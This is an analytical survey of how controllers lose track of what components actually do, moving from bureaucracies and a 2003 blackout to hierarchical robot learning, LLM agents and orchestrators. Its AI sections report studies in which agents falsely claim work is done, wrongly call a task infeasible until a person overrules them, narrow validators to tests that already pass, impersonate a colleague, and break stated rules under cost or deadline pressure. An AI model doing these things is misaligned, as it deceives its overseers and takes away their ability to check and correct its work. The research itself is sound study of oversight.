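Some commands are impossible to carry out in full. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who apply public policy to individual people. They have more cases than they have time for, and their rules don't fit every case, so they have to choose. Lipsky argues that their choices and routines in effect become the policy the public gets, whatever the legislature wrote.

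Suppose a welfare worker has 60 cases a week, must spend an hour on each, and works 40 hours. She can comply fully in at most two-thirds of the cases. If she picks the most urgent ones, the clients who miss out are those who can most easily wait. She could reach the same compliance rate by picking the easiest cases, but then the neediest clients would get nothing. Lipsky describes this as a common temptation when managers count completed cases. His evidence is mainly observation and case studies, so it is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

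Staff normally fill the gaps in their instructions, and they can do damage when they stop doing so. In a work-to-rule action, employees protest by following every rule to the letter. Joseph McCartin's *Collision Course* (2011) recounts how the new American air traffic controllers' union did this in the summer of 1968. Here the air traffic controllers were the components, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which wrote their rules, was the controller. In what it called Operation Air Safety, the union told its members to keep strictly to the required distances between aircraft, which they often shortened slightly to keep traffic moving, and long delays followed.

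An invented example shows the mechanism. If aircraft approach a runway at 150 knots and 2.5 nautical miles apart, one lands every minute, or 60 an hour. At 3 miles apart, only 50 land. If 55 arrive each hour, the airport can land them all at the shorter spacing, but at the longer spacing the queue grows by five aircraft an hour, and after six hours a new arrival waits 36 minutes. Whether the strict spacing was harmful overall depends on how dangerous the usual shortcuts were, and the union's stated reason for it was that the shortcuts were unsafe.

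Alexandre Mas (2008), in *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production*, studied how a long dispute in the 1990s at Caterpillar, an American manufacturer, affected the quality of its construction machinery. Some workers returned from a strike without a contract, and their union encouraged them to work to rule. Machines from the affected plants later sold for less at auction than comparable ones, and Mas estimated that their lower quality cost users at least $400 million. The dispute also involved strikes, replacement workers and much ill feeling, so working to rule may account for only part of the loss.

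## Planners and executors inside one AI system

In some AI systems, one module, the planner, sets subgoals, and another, the executor, turns each subgoal into movements. The planner can judge whether the executor complied only from stored data. When both are still learning, a missed subgoal spoils the task and also gives the planner misleading evidence about what its commands do.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the program into levels. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a design with two levels, a planner and an executor. Every few steps, the planner sets a new subgoal, such as a position for a simulated four-legged robot to reach. The planner receives the task's reward, while the executor's reward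 rises as it gets closer to the subgoal.

### How a missed subgoal becomes a false lesson

Suppose a robot starts in the corner of a grid, at square (0,0), and its charger is three squares east, at (3,0). The executor has three moves to reach each subgoal. Early in training, it goes north when the subgoal is east and east when the subgoal is north. The planner receives 0 if the robot reaches the charger and −1 if it doesn't.

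1. The planner correctly sets the subgoal (3,0).
2. The executor goes north three times and ends at (0,3).
3. The system stores a record that pairs the subgoal (3,0) with a reward of −1.
4. On another attempt, the planner sets the subgoal (0,3). The executor goes east and reaches the charger, so the new record pairs (0,3) with a reward of 0.
5. The planner learns to send the robot north when it wants the charger.

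That lesson works as long as the executor mixes up the directions. Once further training fixes the mix-up, an order to go north takes the robot north, but the old records still count in favour of that order. The system could discard those records, but the robot would then need much more practice, because methods that reuse stored experience generally learn from fewer trials.

### Two ways to correct the record

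HIRO keeps the actions and the result in each record but changes the subgoal, looking for one that would make the current executor take the same actions. It tests ten candidates: the original subgoal, the place the robot actually reached, and eight random points around that place. For each candidate, HIRO computes the action the current executor would take at every step and adds up the squared differences from the recorded actions. The candidate with the smallest total goes into the record.

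*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler rule in its Hierarchical Actor-Critic. The rule replaces a missed subgoal with the state the robot reached, as if the planner had set that state as the subgoal and the executor had reached it. The table shows the subgoal each method would put in the two records from the grid.

| Original record | HIRO, directions still mixed up | HIRO, executor now obedient | Hierarchical Actor-Critic |
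|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal (3,0), ended at (0,3), reward −1 | (3,0) | (0,3) | (0,3) |
| Subgoal (0,3), ended at the charger (3,0), reward 0 | (0,3) | (3,0) | (3,0) |

Hierarchical Actor-Critic trains the planner to send the executor to the charger from the start, even though the executor can't yet get there. HIRO's records match the executor's current behavior, so the planner may learn little of lasting use until that behavior stabilizes.

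In tests on three simulated robots, Hierarchical Actor-Critic clearly beat HIRO. But it also stores extra copies of its records in which a place the robot reached becomes the goal, and HIRO has nothing similar, so the tests don't show which way of relabelling is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling methods themselves in a simulated maze. Both helped, and HIRO's did better, but one maze isn't enough to settle the question.

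### Subgoals that are out of reach

Replacing every missed subgoal with the place reached leaves only places within three moves of the robot in the planner's records. These records provide no evidence about a subgoal like (9,0), so the planner's estimate of its value is a guess. If the guess is too high, the planner will keep choosing that subgoal even though the robot can't reach it in three moves.

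Levy and colleagues therefore test a random share of the subgoals. During a test, the executor must follow its current policy without the random variations it uses to explore. If it misses the subgoal, the planner gets a penalty based on the move limit, which is −3 on the grid. The subgoal (9,0) fails every test, so its estimated value falls towards −3. The charger also fails tests while the executor still mixes up directions, but most of the records for that subgoal come from relabelling and carry a reward of 0. If there are nine of those for each failed test, the average is −0.3, and the planner still favours the charger.

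Agents did worse without these tests. They also did worse when the planner was penalized for every miss, probably because many misses came from the executor's random exploration rather than the subgoal.

The robot uses three moves on each failed test. An executor could avoid this by reporting that a subgoal is infeasible before it moves, as the assistant nurse in the trauma room did when she said at once that she could not reach. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the executor reports only the state it reached, but it already estimates its total reward, which roughly indicates whether the subgoal is feasible. It receives −1 for each move that leaves it short of the subgoal, so arriving on the third move scores −2. An estimate of −3 therefore means that the executor is predicted not to arrive within its three moves.

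The executor's feasibility reports would be only as accurate as its training allowed. Early in training, it might well report that the charger is out of reach. If the planner then stopped setting the charger as a subgoal, the executor would get less practice at reaching it and might never correct the report. A planner that relies on feasibility reports should therefore still test some of the subgoals that the executor rejects.

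### Robots that take commands in words

HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic train both modules together and express subgoals as numbers. Many newer robots instead use an already trained language model as the planner, and it writes commands in words for a separate motor policy. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the motor policy in these systems usually accepts only a fixed set of commands learned in training. A planner that doesn't learn from the executor's records can't draw false lessons from them, but it also doesn't find out what the executor can do.

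The motor policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLAs on variations of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by about 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. One of the best policies, OpenVLA-OFT, was barely affected, but this may not reflect skill with language, since its success on one group of tasks hardly changed when it was given no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to continue with the original task.

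A policy can score well without reading its instructions because LIBERO usually sets only one task for each arrangement of objects. *APT* (2026) gives a short proof of why training on such data teaches a policy so little about language. If v is the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action once the picture is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the picture. If each scene has only one task, this uncertainty is zero, so a policy that ignores language can fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find such a policy because it is simpler. If each scene has four equally common tasks, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and a policy that ignores language succeeds at most a quarter of the time.

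*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows the same effect in practice by replacing every instruction with a generic one such as "do something". A modified version of a policy called π0 still succeeded 96.2% of the time on the group of tasks about picking out objects, but 5.4% of the time on a group in which several tasks share one scene.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote new tasks for the existing LIBERO scenes. A newer policy, π0.5, succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at the new ones. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 attempts. Yet *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the same policy scores 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus. The language part of LIBERO-Plus rewords the same task, so a policy can ignore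 the words there without lowering its score.

Some failures in LangGap may come from unfamiliar movements rather than ignored instructions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoided this problem by using only movements the policies had already learned. One policy, GR00T-N1.6, followed instructions about position 100% of the time and instructions about colour 5% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. A score that far below chance means the instruction did affect the policy, which had learned to move down at the word "red" wherever the red object was.

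"Ignoring instructions" does not quite describe every policy. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six policies for a different object in a familiar scene. Three went where the scene's usual task would have taken them. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the requested object had been during training, although it had been moved.

### Attempts at a remedy

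More varied training data helps, but not reliably. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a single new task from 3.75% to 90%, a gain they attributed to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. When the training also included all 40 original tasks, success on the new ones was only 4%.

Zhang and colleagues changed how the robot-control model π0.5 uses an instruction, without retraining it. The instruction reaches the part of the model that chooses movements both directly and through the image, where it helps to locate the object. When the object had been moved, the arm closed on it in 29 of 200 attempts. That fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the image route and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success on a larger set of moved objects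 from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Detailed commands from a planner can lower an executor's success rate. Park and colleagues had a vision-language model watch a simulated robot arm and tell it how to carry out each step. Three general-purpose policies succeeded 69.4% of the time on their own and 56.5% with this constant guidance. For two policies designed to follow instructions better, the success rate fell further, from 62.8% to 45.8%. Guidance given only after the planner detected a failure made little difference.

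Bad advice could explain some of that, so the researchers also reran failed attempts with a correction written afterwards. Of the 50 corrections they checked, 44 fitted the actual failure. The general-purpose policies recovered in 12.8% of cases with the correction and in 11.8% when its advice was reversed. A plain retry with a new random seed recovered 28.2%. The corrected runs kept the old seed, which gave the retry an advantage, but that can't explain why reversed advice did almost as well as good advice.

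Park and colleagues suspect the training data is at fault, because each demonstration has only one instruction for its whole length. When they added descriptions of the separate movements, the policies moved in the advised direction in about 84% of cases, up from 53% (chance would give 50%), but task success did not consistently rise.

These policies also can't signal to the planner that a command is infeasible, since a VLA outputs only movements. An arm given an impossible command will probably do something familiar instead, and the planner has to detect the failure from the camera images.

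### Many instructions at once

Language models follow written instructions much better than these robot policies do, but a planner can give them too many. IFScale (2025), a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best models included only 68% of the words when given all 500 (Kutomanov, 2026, *Instruction Capacity*). Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily or lost most of their accuracy early. With long word lists, most errors were omissions.

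Harder instructions overload a model much sooner. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 newer models between one and twelve constraints on a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid, and checked the results with a program. With k constraints, the average share that the models met was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

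This gives 72% for one constraint, 41% for eight and 29% for twelve. The chance of meeting every constraint falls much faster, to 5.7% for eight. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Letting a model correct its own work, or try five times, let it handle only one or two more constraints.

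Vasileva finds that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, though the averages alone don't show this. If every model met each of eight constraints 41% of the time, independently, fewer than one text in a thousand would meet all eight. The measured rate is much higher, at 5.7%, probably because the average mixes strong and weak models. For example, if one model meets each constraint 95% of the time and fourteen others do so 37% of the time, the average is also 41%, but about 4.5% of their texts meet all eight.

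*AGENTIF* (2025) found about 12 constraints in a typical agent prompt and suggests splitting such tasks into smaller ones. By Vasileva's formula, a model given 12 constraints at once would meet about 3.5 of them, while four calls with three constraints each would meet about 7.3. Even then, the chance of meeting all 12 would be under 1%. Some constraints, such as a word limit for the whole report, can't be split.

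No single number marks the point at which a model has too many instructions. Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model than GPT-5.5, can follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy when each rule only replaces one word with another. Measured compliance also depends on how answers are checked. In one earlier study that Kutomanov cites, a language model judged that 65.7% of answers followed all ten instructions, but a program found that only 21.3% did.

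### Why agents break rules they have read

An agent can also ignore a single, simple rule when something else in its prompt conflicts with it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner supplier. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

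When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 made some models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. If the chance of a fine is 10%, breaking the rule costs $240 on average and saves $2,400, so a small fine can make a violation look profitable. With a large and likely fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

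Okamoto and colleagues used more neutral wording in their tests of social pressure. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, while news that another had escaped an audit lowered it by 28 points. Deadlines had the most consistent effect. When an employee said that the purchase was urgent and the stated fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored 100% compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

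The neutral wording makes these results harder to interpret. As the paper quotes it, the prompt states only that the state "has enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k", which doesn't tell the assistant to use certified suppliers. A third wording states that certification isn't mandatory. The paper counts an uncertified choice as a violation under all three wordings, so its overall compliance rates, from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, measure caution as well as obedience. The effect of the small fine is better evidence of rule-breaking, because it appeared even when the rule was explicit. Each figure for a single condition comes from at most 25 trials, so only the large differences mean much.

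Where a rule appears can matter as much as how it is worded. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents the same rules either in the user's instructions or in a document they found while working. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the most compliant models in the purchasing test, broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when the user gave it and in 64.9% when it was in a document. All twelve models in that test broke the rule more often when it was in a document. A planner that leaves a rule in an attached file, instead of repeating it in the command, therefore risks the executor breaking it.

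Most violations in the purchasing test were at least visible in the agent's stated reasoning, which mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,700 cases. Asking an agent to double-check its choice often led it to switch to a certified supplier. In the other 4% of cases, the agent recommended a supplier on price, quality or delivery without mentioning the regulation.

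## When the controller is misinformed about what was done

An orchestrator that receives a supplier recommendation with no mention of the regulation will probably place the order and move on to the next task. Its planning may be sound, but it is mistaken about what the subagent did. Partial compliance can therefore make a good controller unreliable if nobody reports the shortfall.

### Two rounds of the loop

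Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 300 milligrams per decilitre and should be 140, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 20. (These numbers are invented, and real dosing is more complicated.)

1. The doctor orders 8 units, which should lower the blood sugar by 160. The injection pen jams and delivers only 4. The nurse doesn't notice and records 8. The blood sugar falls to 220.
2. The doctor measures it and concludes from the chart that each unit lowers this patient's blood sugar by only 10. To lower it by another 80, she orders 8 more units. This time the pen works, and the blood sugar falls by 160 to 60, which is dangerously low.

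The doctor reasoned correctly from the chart. If it had said 4 units, she would have ordered 4 more and reached 140.

The harm comes when the pen delivers her second order in full. If it had jammed halfway again, the patient would have received 4 units and reached exactly 140. More generally, suppose a component delivers a share c₁ of the first command and c₂ of the second, and the controller believes it delivered everything both times. The second command then produces c₂/c₁ times the intended change. A constant shortfall cancels out because the controller's mistaken estimate of the response compensates for it. Here the ratio is 2, so the patient gets twice the intended drop. Repairing the pen without telling the doctor can therefore be dangerous.

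Measuring the blood sugar helps, because otherwise she would assume it had reached 140 and stop treatment while it was still 220. But a jammed pen or a resistant patient could explain a reading of 220. To tell them apart, she also needs to know the dose the patient received, for example by checking how much insulin is left in the pen.

### The control room in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The investigators' *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that it affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. The trouble began on the grid of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

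The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working shortly after 2 p.m., but the operators did not know. They relied on alarms to learn of faults, so a failed alarm system looked the same to them as a healthy grid. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's main transmission lines touched trees and disconnected. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) cites a company statement that FirstEnergy failed to notice the line failures because the alarm wasn't working.

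The regional monitor, the Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator (MISO), tracked the grid separately, but its system had failed too. MISO used a state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of a whole grid from scattered measurements. The program listed an out-of-service line as in service, so it couldn't produce a usable result. An analyst fixed the error but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, and later a second wrong line status spoiled the results again. MISO therefore couldn't work out in time how the next failure in Ohio would affect the grid.

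The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* shows how quickly the operators' information went out of date. Investigators simulated the grid as it stood at 3:05 p.m. and tested more than 800 possible failures, none of which would have pushed a line or a voltage past its limit. Once the first line was lost, two of the same failures would immediately have overloaded several other lines. The rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure after finding it in this state, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their grid had become insecure.

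FirstEnergy's operators were also poorly informed before the alarms failed. The company's summer study assumed that one generating unit would be out of service, but four were out by 1:31 p.m. Investigators found no plan for the sudden loss of the Perry nuclear plant, the most critical unit in the Cleveland area. The area could have carried only another 150 MW of demand if Perry had failed just before the first line did, and voltage would have been close to collapse if Perry had failed just afterwards.

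FirstEnergy's operators did receive some evidence of trouble. A MISO spokeswoman told Shepard that MISO and FirstEnergy talked at least three times as the problems escalated. A neighbouring utility also phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm and saw no problem. They thought they had little to deal with, unlike Spain's operators in 2025, who were busy and may have struggled to keep track of the grid.

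The grid's operators needed to disconnect customers, but they believed the grid was healthy and so saw no reason to. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator, Silverstein, says that cutting 1,500 MW in northern Ohio would have kept the blackout local. That is only 2.4% of the demand in the area that lost power, but about an eighth of FirstEnergy's peak load that day.

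*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that set the reliability rules, traces the causes to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and argues that there is no point in blaming a tree for touching a line. The same reasoning applies to the alarm software. Software sometimes fails, and a watchdog that warned the operators when the alarms stopped would have corrected their most dangerous mistake, the belief that the alarms were still working.

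### What a worker reports and what it achieves

LLM agents often report doing more than they have done. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a team of agents designed around this problem. Reboot rewrites programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Translating each of the six programs took 28 to 90 hours, too long for a person to watch every step.

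After each attempt, a worker agent reports one of five statuses to a manager agent. The table compares the report with what the worker achieved. Asking for help means sending the problem to a higher-level program or a person.

| Worker's report | If the report is true | If the report is false | If the worker repeats it without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Manager suggests a next step | Manager suggests a next step | Manager suggests a next step or asks for help |
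| More work needed | Worker continues | Manager suggests a next step | Manager suggests a next step or asks for help |
| Done | Validator confirms it and the system proceeds | Validator rejects it and the manager suggests a next step | Manager asks for help |
| Infeasible | Manager asks for help | Manager asks for help | No separate rule |
| Error | Manager resumes or restarts the worker, or asks for help | No separate rule | No separate rule |

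A false "done" is probably the most dangerous entry, because the next stage builds on the work. A false "blocked" or "infeasible" wastes the worker's ability. In one translation, a worker declared removing all unsafe code infeasible. A person overruled it and suggested another approach. The worker then kept claiming to have finished, although the validator had flagged remaining unsafe code.

Reboot needs both verification and recovery to deal with such a worker. The validator can run tests to show that the code is wrong, but repeated rejections don't help a stuck worker improve. The manager can see from the history that the worker is repeating itself, but not whether the code is right. In this case, the validator found the unsafe code, and the manager recognised the loop and asked for help.

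This division of labour assumes that the manager is reliable. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues normally had Reboot translate a program in stages, starting from a very simple version, but they also tried their largest program in one step. On the first attempt, the worker ran the original C program instead of translating it, and the manager gave up after the system caught this. When the researchers removed the option to give up and tried again, the manager told the validators to check only the tests that already passed. A new manager, brought in to double-check, did the same. The result passed 50 of 83 tests, compared with all 83 when Reboot worked in stages. In this case the researchers were the controllers, and their manager agent gave them a false report.

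### Where errors enter long runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the first error that contributed to the failure. Most came from Who&When, a public collection of failures. It includes runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each complete run and recorded where the error began, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

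In the 88 Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. The symptom, meaning the wrong final output or the end of the run, came a median of 5.5 steps later, or 18 steps later in the longer Magentic-One runs. An orchestrator that looks for the cause just before the symptom will therefore often miss it.

An example from another collection shows how long a false belief can last. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

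In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 60 of those, no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. MAST calls this a verification failure, but that label doesn't identify what the verifier should have checked.

Magentic-One had the most unused warnings. Contradicting evidence appeared in 90% of its 29 runs, and in 41% an agent or tool flagged a problem, often because the orchestrator's progress log showed a loop. The orchestrator then typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Across all 95 runs, no response fully removed the error from the agents' understanding of the task, and only four removed part of it.

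Returning to a saved checkpoint would often not have helped. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have made the same error again.

In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the orchestrator's work. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures. The crashes may explain part of Magentic-One's poor recovery record, since a crash would have cut short any recovery in progress.

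The study didn't have humans check its annotations and, like other collections of failed runs, it includes no successful runs for comparison. The 72% figure therefore doesn't measure how well contradicting evidence predicts failure, but it suggests that many failed runs contained information that could have prompted a correction.

### When warnings don't reach the decision

An orchestrator can also distort an accurate report. Suppose a subagent reports that it checked 40 of the 100 files and found no errors in those 40, and the orchestrator tells the user that the files contain no errors. The user will then issue the next command without knowing that the subagent left 60 files unchecked.

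Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether such limitations survive in a final report. Eight models each played the chair of a British parliamentary committee and wrote reports on 120 inquiries. In each inquiry, two witness claims carried two limitations each, such as a small sample or a short time window. Among the claims a model cited, the share that lost both limitations ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A prompt that listed the chair's duties lowered the average from 47% to 33%.

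These rates are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures. Three people labelled a sample of the reports, and their estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%, evidently because they disagreed about what counts as keeping a limitation.

The models did much better when they could check a report against a record. In simulated court cases, one lawyer misstated a procedural fact, such as the lower court's decision, but the case record was correct. The models repeated the error as fact in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. Some models may have remembered the real cases, so the low rate doesn't prove that they checked the record. When the prompt didn't list the judge's duties, the models pointed out the error in only 9% of rulings.

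The models had more trouble in another test, where they had to weigh several reports against each other. They were given a full research paper, one specific review that favoured the real conference's decision, and three vague reviews that favoured the opposite decision. On average, they followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions. They went against the conference's decision 31% of the time when they saw only the paper, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points. Xie and colleagues treat the conference's decision only as a reference point, because it may have been wrong.

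A subagent's label can affect whose report the orchestrator asks for and believes. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one with a hidden risky goal. The orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents belonged to their own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed.

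Across 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software, the orchestrator relied on the risky subagent in an average of 72.0% of the cases where another subagent's evidence contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100%. This average may rest on fairly few runs, since the paper lists only 760 of its 27,826 valid runs as cases where a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. A language model scored the runs, though it agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96.

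Consulting more subagents did not solve the problem. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk persisted in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, but in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Some of the software also failed to pass on warnings, so the orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks with a program called OpenCode but in only 20.0% with another called OpenClaw.

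### A valid form with poor evidence

Many pipelines check that each agent's output has the right format before passing it on. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows how little such a check may reveal. Rahman made three damaged versions of each of 60 cases based on consumer complaints, by compressing the evidence, removing parts of it or adding conflicting material. GLM-5.2 then processed every version in three stages: making a decision, auditing it and escalating problems.

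| Evidence at the decision stage | Outputs in a valid format | Outputs that Rahman counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 51% |
| Compressed | 85% | 0% |
| Partly missing | 58% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 0% |

A controller that saw only the first column of results would trust the compressed evidence most. The increase for partly missing evidence is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two increases are too large for chance to easily explain.

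The zeros may partly reflect how Rahman defines success. An output succeeds only if its format is valid and the model's own judgement field is positive, so a model that correctly answered that the evidence was inadequate would count as a failure. This may have happened often, because all 141 validly formatted audits of damaged cases flagged the damage. The study is good evidence that a validly formatted output can lack adequate support, but weaker evidence that the model handled the damage badly.

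Detection didn't lead to recovery here either. None of the 112 validly formatted escalation outputs for damaged cases counted as recovered. If the escalation stage had no way to get the missing evidence, it could do little more than report the gap. A useful recovery step would need access to the original documents or to a person who had them.

### Measuring, requiring evidence and sampling

The most direct remedy is to measure the result without relying on the component that reports it. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, and checking beliefs against the outside environment could have caught it in 43%. These estimates come from the model that annotated the runs, and nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place.

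The measurement must also fail independently of the report. FirstEnergy's alarms and MISO's state estimator were separate systems, but both were down during the same afternoon in 2003. A check also needs something to compare. Mao and colleagues made one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, verify before acting. With OpenCode, this improved six of eight safety and performance measures and raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. With OpenClaw, which returned safer responses far less often, six of the eight measures got worse.

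Requiring evidence of completion often takes the controller less work, because the component collects it. A worker might have to attach a test log, or a subagent might have to link each claim to the page it came from. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged a record of where each fact came from to be the most direct control in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control. Many of the errors in those runs were fabrications. In some, an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real password or file location, and the tool still reported success.

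A component can supply evidence that it did a job without having done it. For example, when Reboot's worker ran the old C program, the output could have looked right even if the worker had translated nothing. Evidence is more convincing if it comes from outside the component and would be hard to produce without doing the work.

Sampling saves effort by checking only some reports. If a share f of the reports is false and the controller checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is

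1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10% of reports are false, checking 22 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false report. If 1% are false, the same chance requires checking about 230. This assumes each check is accurate and the total number of reports is large.

Suppose a controller receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are false. Checking 22 at random will probably reveal that the component is unreliable, but will miss about 98 of the false reports. Checking all 1,000 against an independent measurement that detects 95% of false reports would miss about 5. Sampling is useful for deciding how far to trust a component, but a doctor shouldn't rely on it to confirm a single dose of insulin.

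The component must not know or choose which cases will be checked. Reboot's translations passed every test the agents had, but only 62% to 92% of hidden tests written separately for each program. The agents reported accurately on the tests they had, so more evidence from those tests would not have revealed the gap. Writing the hidden tests took one researcher about 10 to 20 hours per program. A manager that can narrow the validators' instructions, as Reboot's did, shouldn't choose the cases either.

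## How a local failure spreads through the system

If one agent accepts a false report, the damage depends on whether the others correct the mistake, ignore it or build on it. If they build on it, their own output can mislead the agents after them. This can become a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one makes the next more likely. Most of the agents in a cascade may do their own work correctly and still pass the error on.

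### When an error grows

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a cascade much like an epidemic. The model follows one false claim, such as a wrong software version number, through a team of LLM agents that work in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

The model has two rates. The adoption rate β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading a message from one agent that has adopted it. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the claim now. It avoids adopting the claim only if it resists every agent whose messages it reads, so its probability in the next round is

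sᵢ′ = (1−δ)sᵢ + (1−sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1−βsⱼ)]

where the product covers each agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers a new adoption.

At the start, all the probabilities are small. The factor (1−sᵢ) is then close to 1, and the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ, which leaves

sᵢ′ ≈ (1−δ)sᵢ + β∑sⱼ

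Now take a hub that exchanges messages with w workers, who don't talk to each other. If the hub holds the claim with probability h and each worker holds it with probability x, then

- h′ = (1−δ)h + βwx
- x′ = (1−δ)x + βh

When h is √w times x, both probabilities change by the same factor each round, 1 − δ + β√w. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means that β√w is greater than δ. For a network of any other shape, √w gives way to ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. This is the factor by which the links would keep multiplying a signal from round to round. The general condition for early growth is

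βρ > δ

The table uses invented rates of β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5.

| Workers | ρ | Growth factor per round | What happens to a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | Dies out |
| 4 | 2 | 0.90 | Dies out |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.99 | Dies out slowly |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1.03 | Grows slowly |
| 9 | 3 | 1.10 | Grows |

A team can therefore become prone to cascades by getting larger, even if no agent gets worse. The layout matters too. In an open discussion, where every agent reads every other, ρ is one less than the number of agents, so five agents have ρ = 4. If one of the five is a hub, ρ is only 2. The same error grows by 30% a round in the open discussion but shrinks by 10% a round with the hub.

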